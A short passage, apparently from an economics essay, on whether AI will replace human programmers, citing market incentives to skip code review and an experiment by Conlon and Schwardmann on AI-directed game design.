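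Programming has the least in common with chess. Most users don't know or care who wrote their software, and rivals can undercut a firm just as they can in data labelling. Checking a machine's code takes time, so in a competitive market a firm that can safely skip it will move faster. There could still be work for people if cheaper software leads to much more demand for it and someone has to decide what it should do. But the designers in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment had roughly that job, telling an AI agent what game to make, and buyers paid more when another AI gave the instructions.
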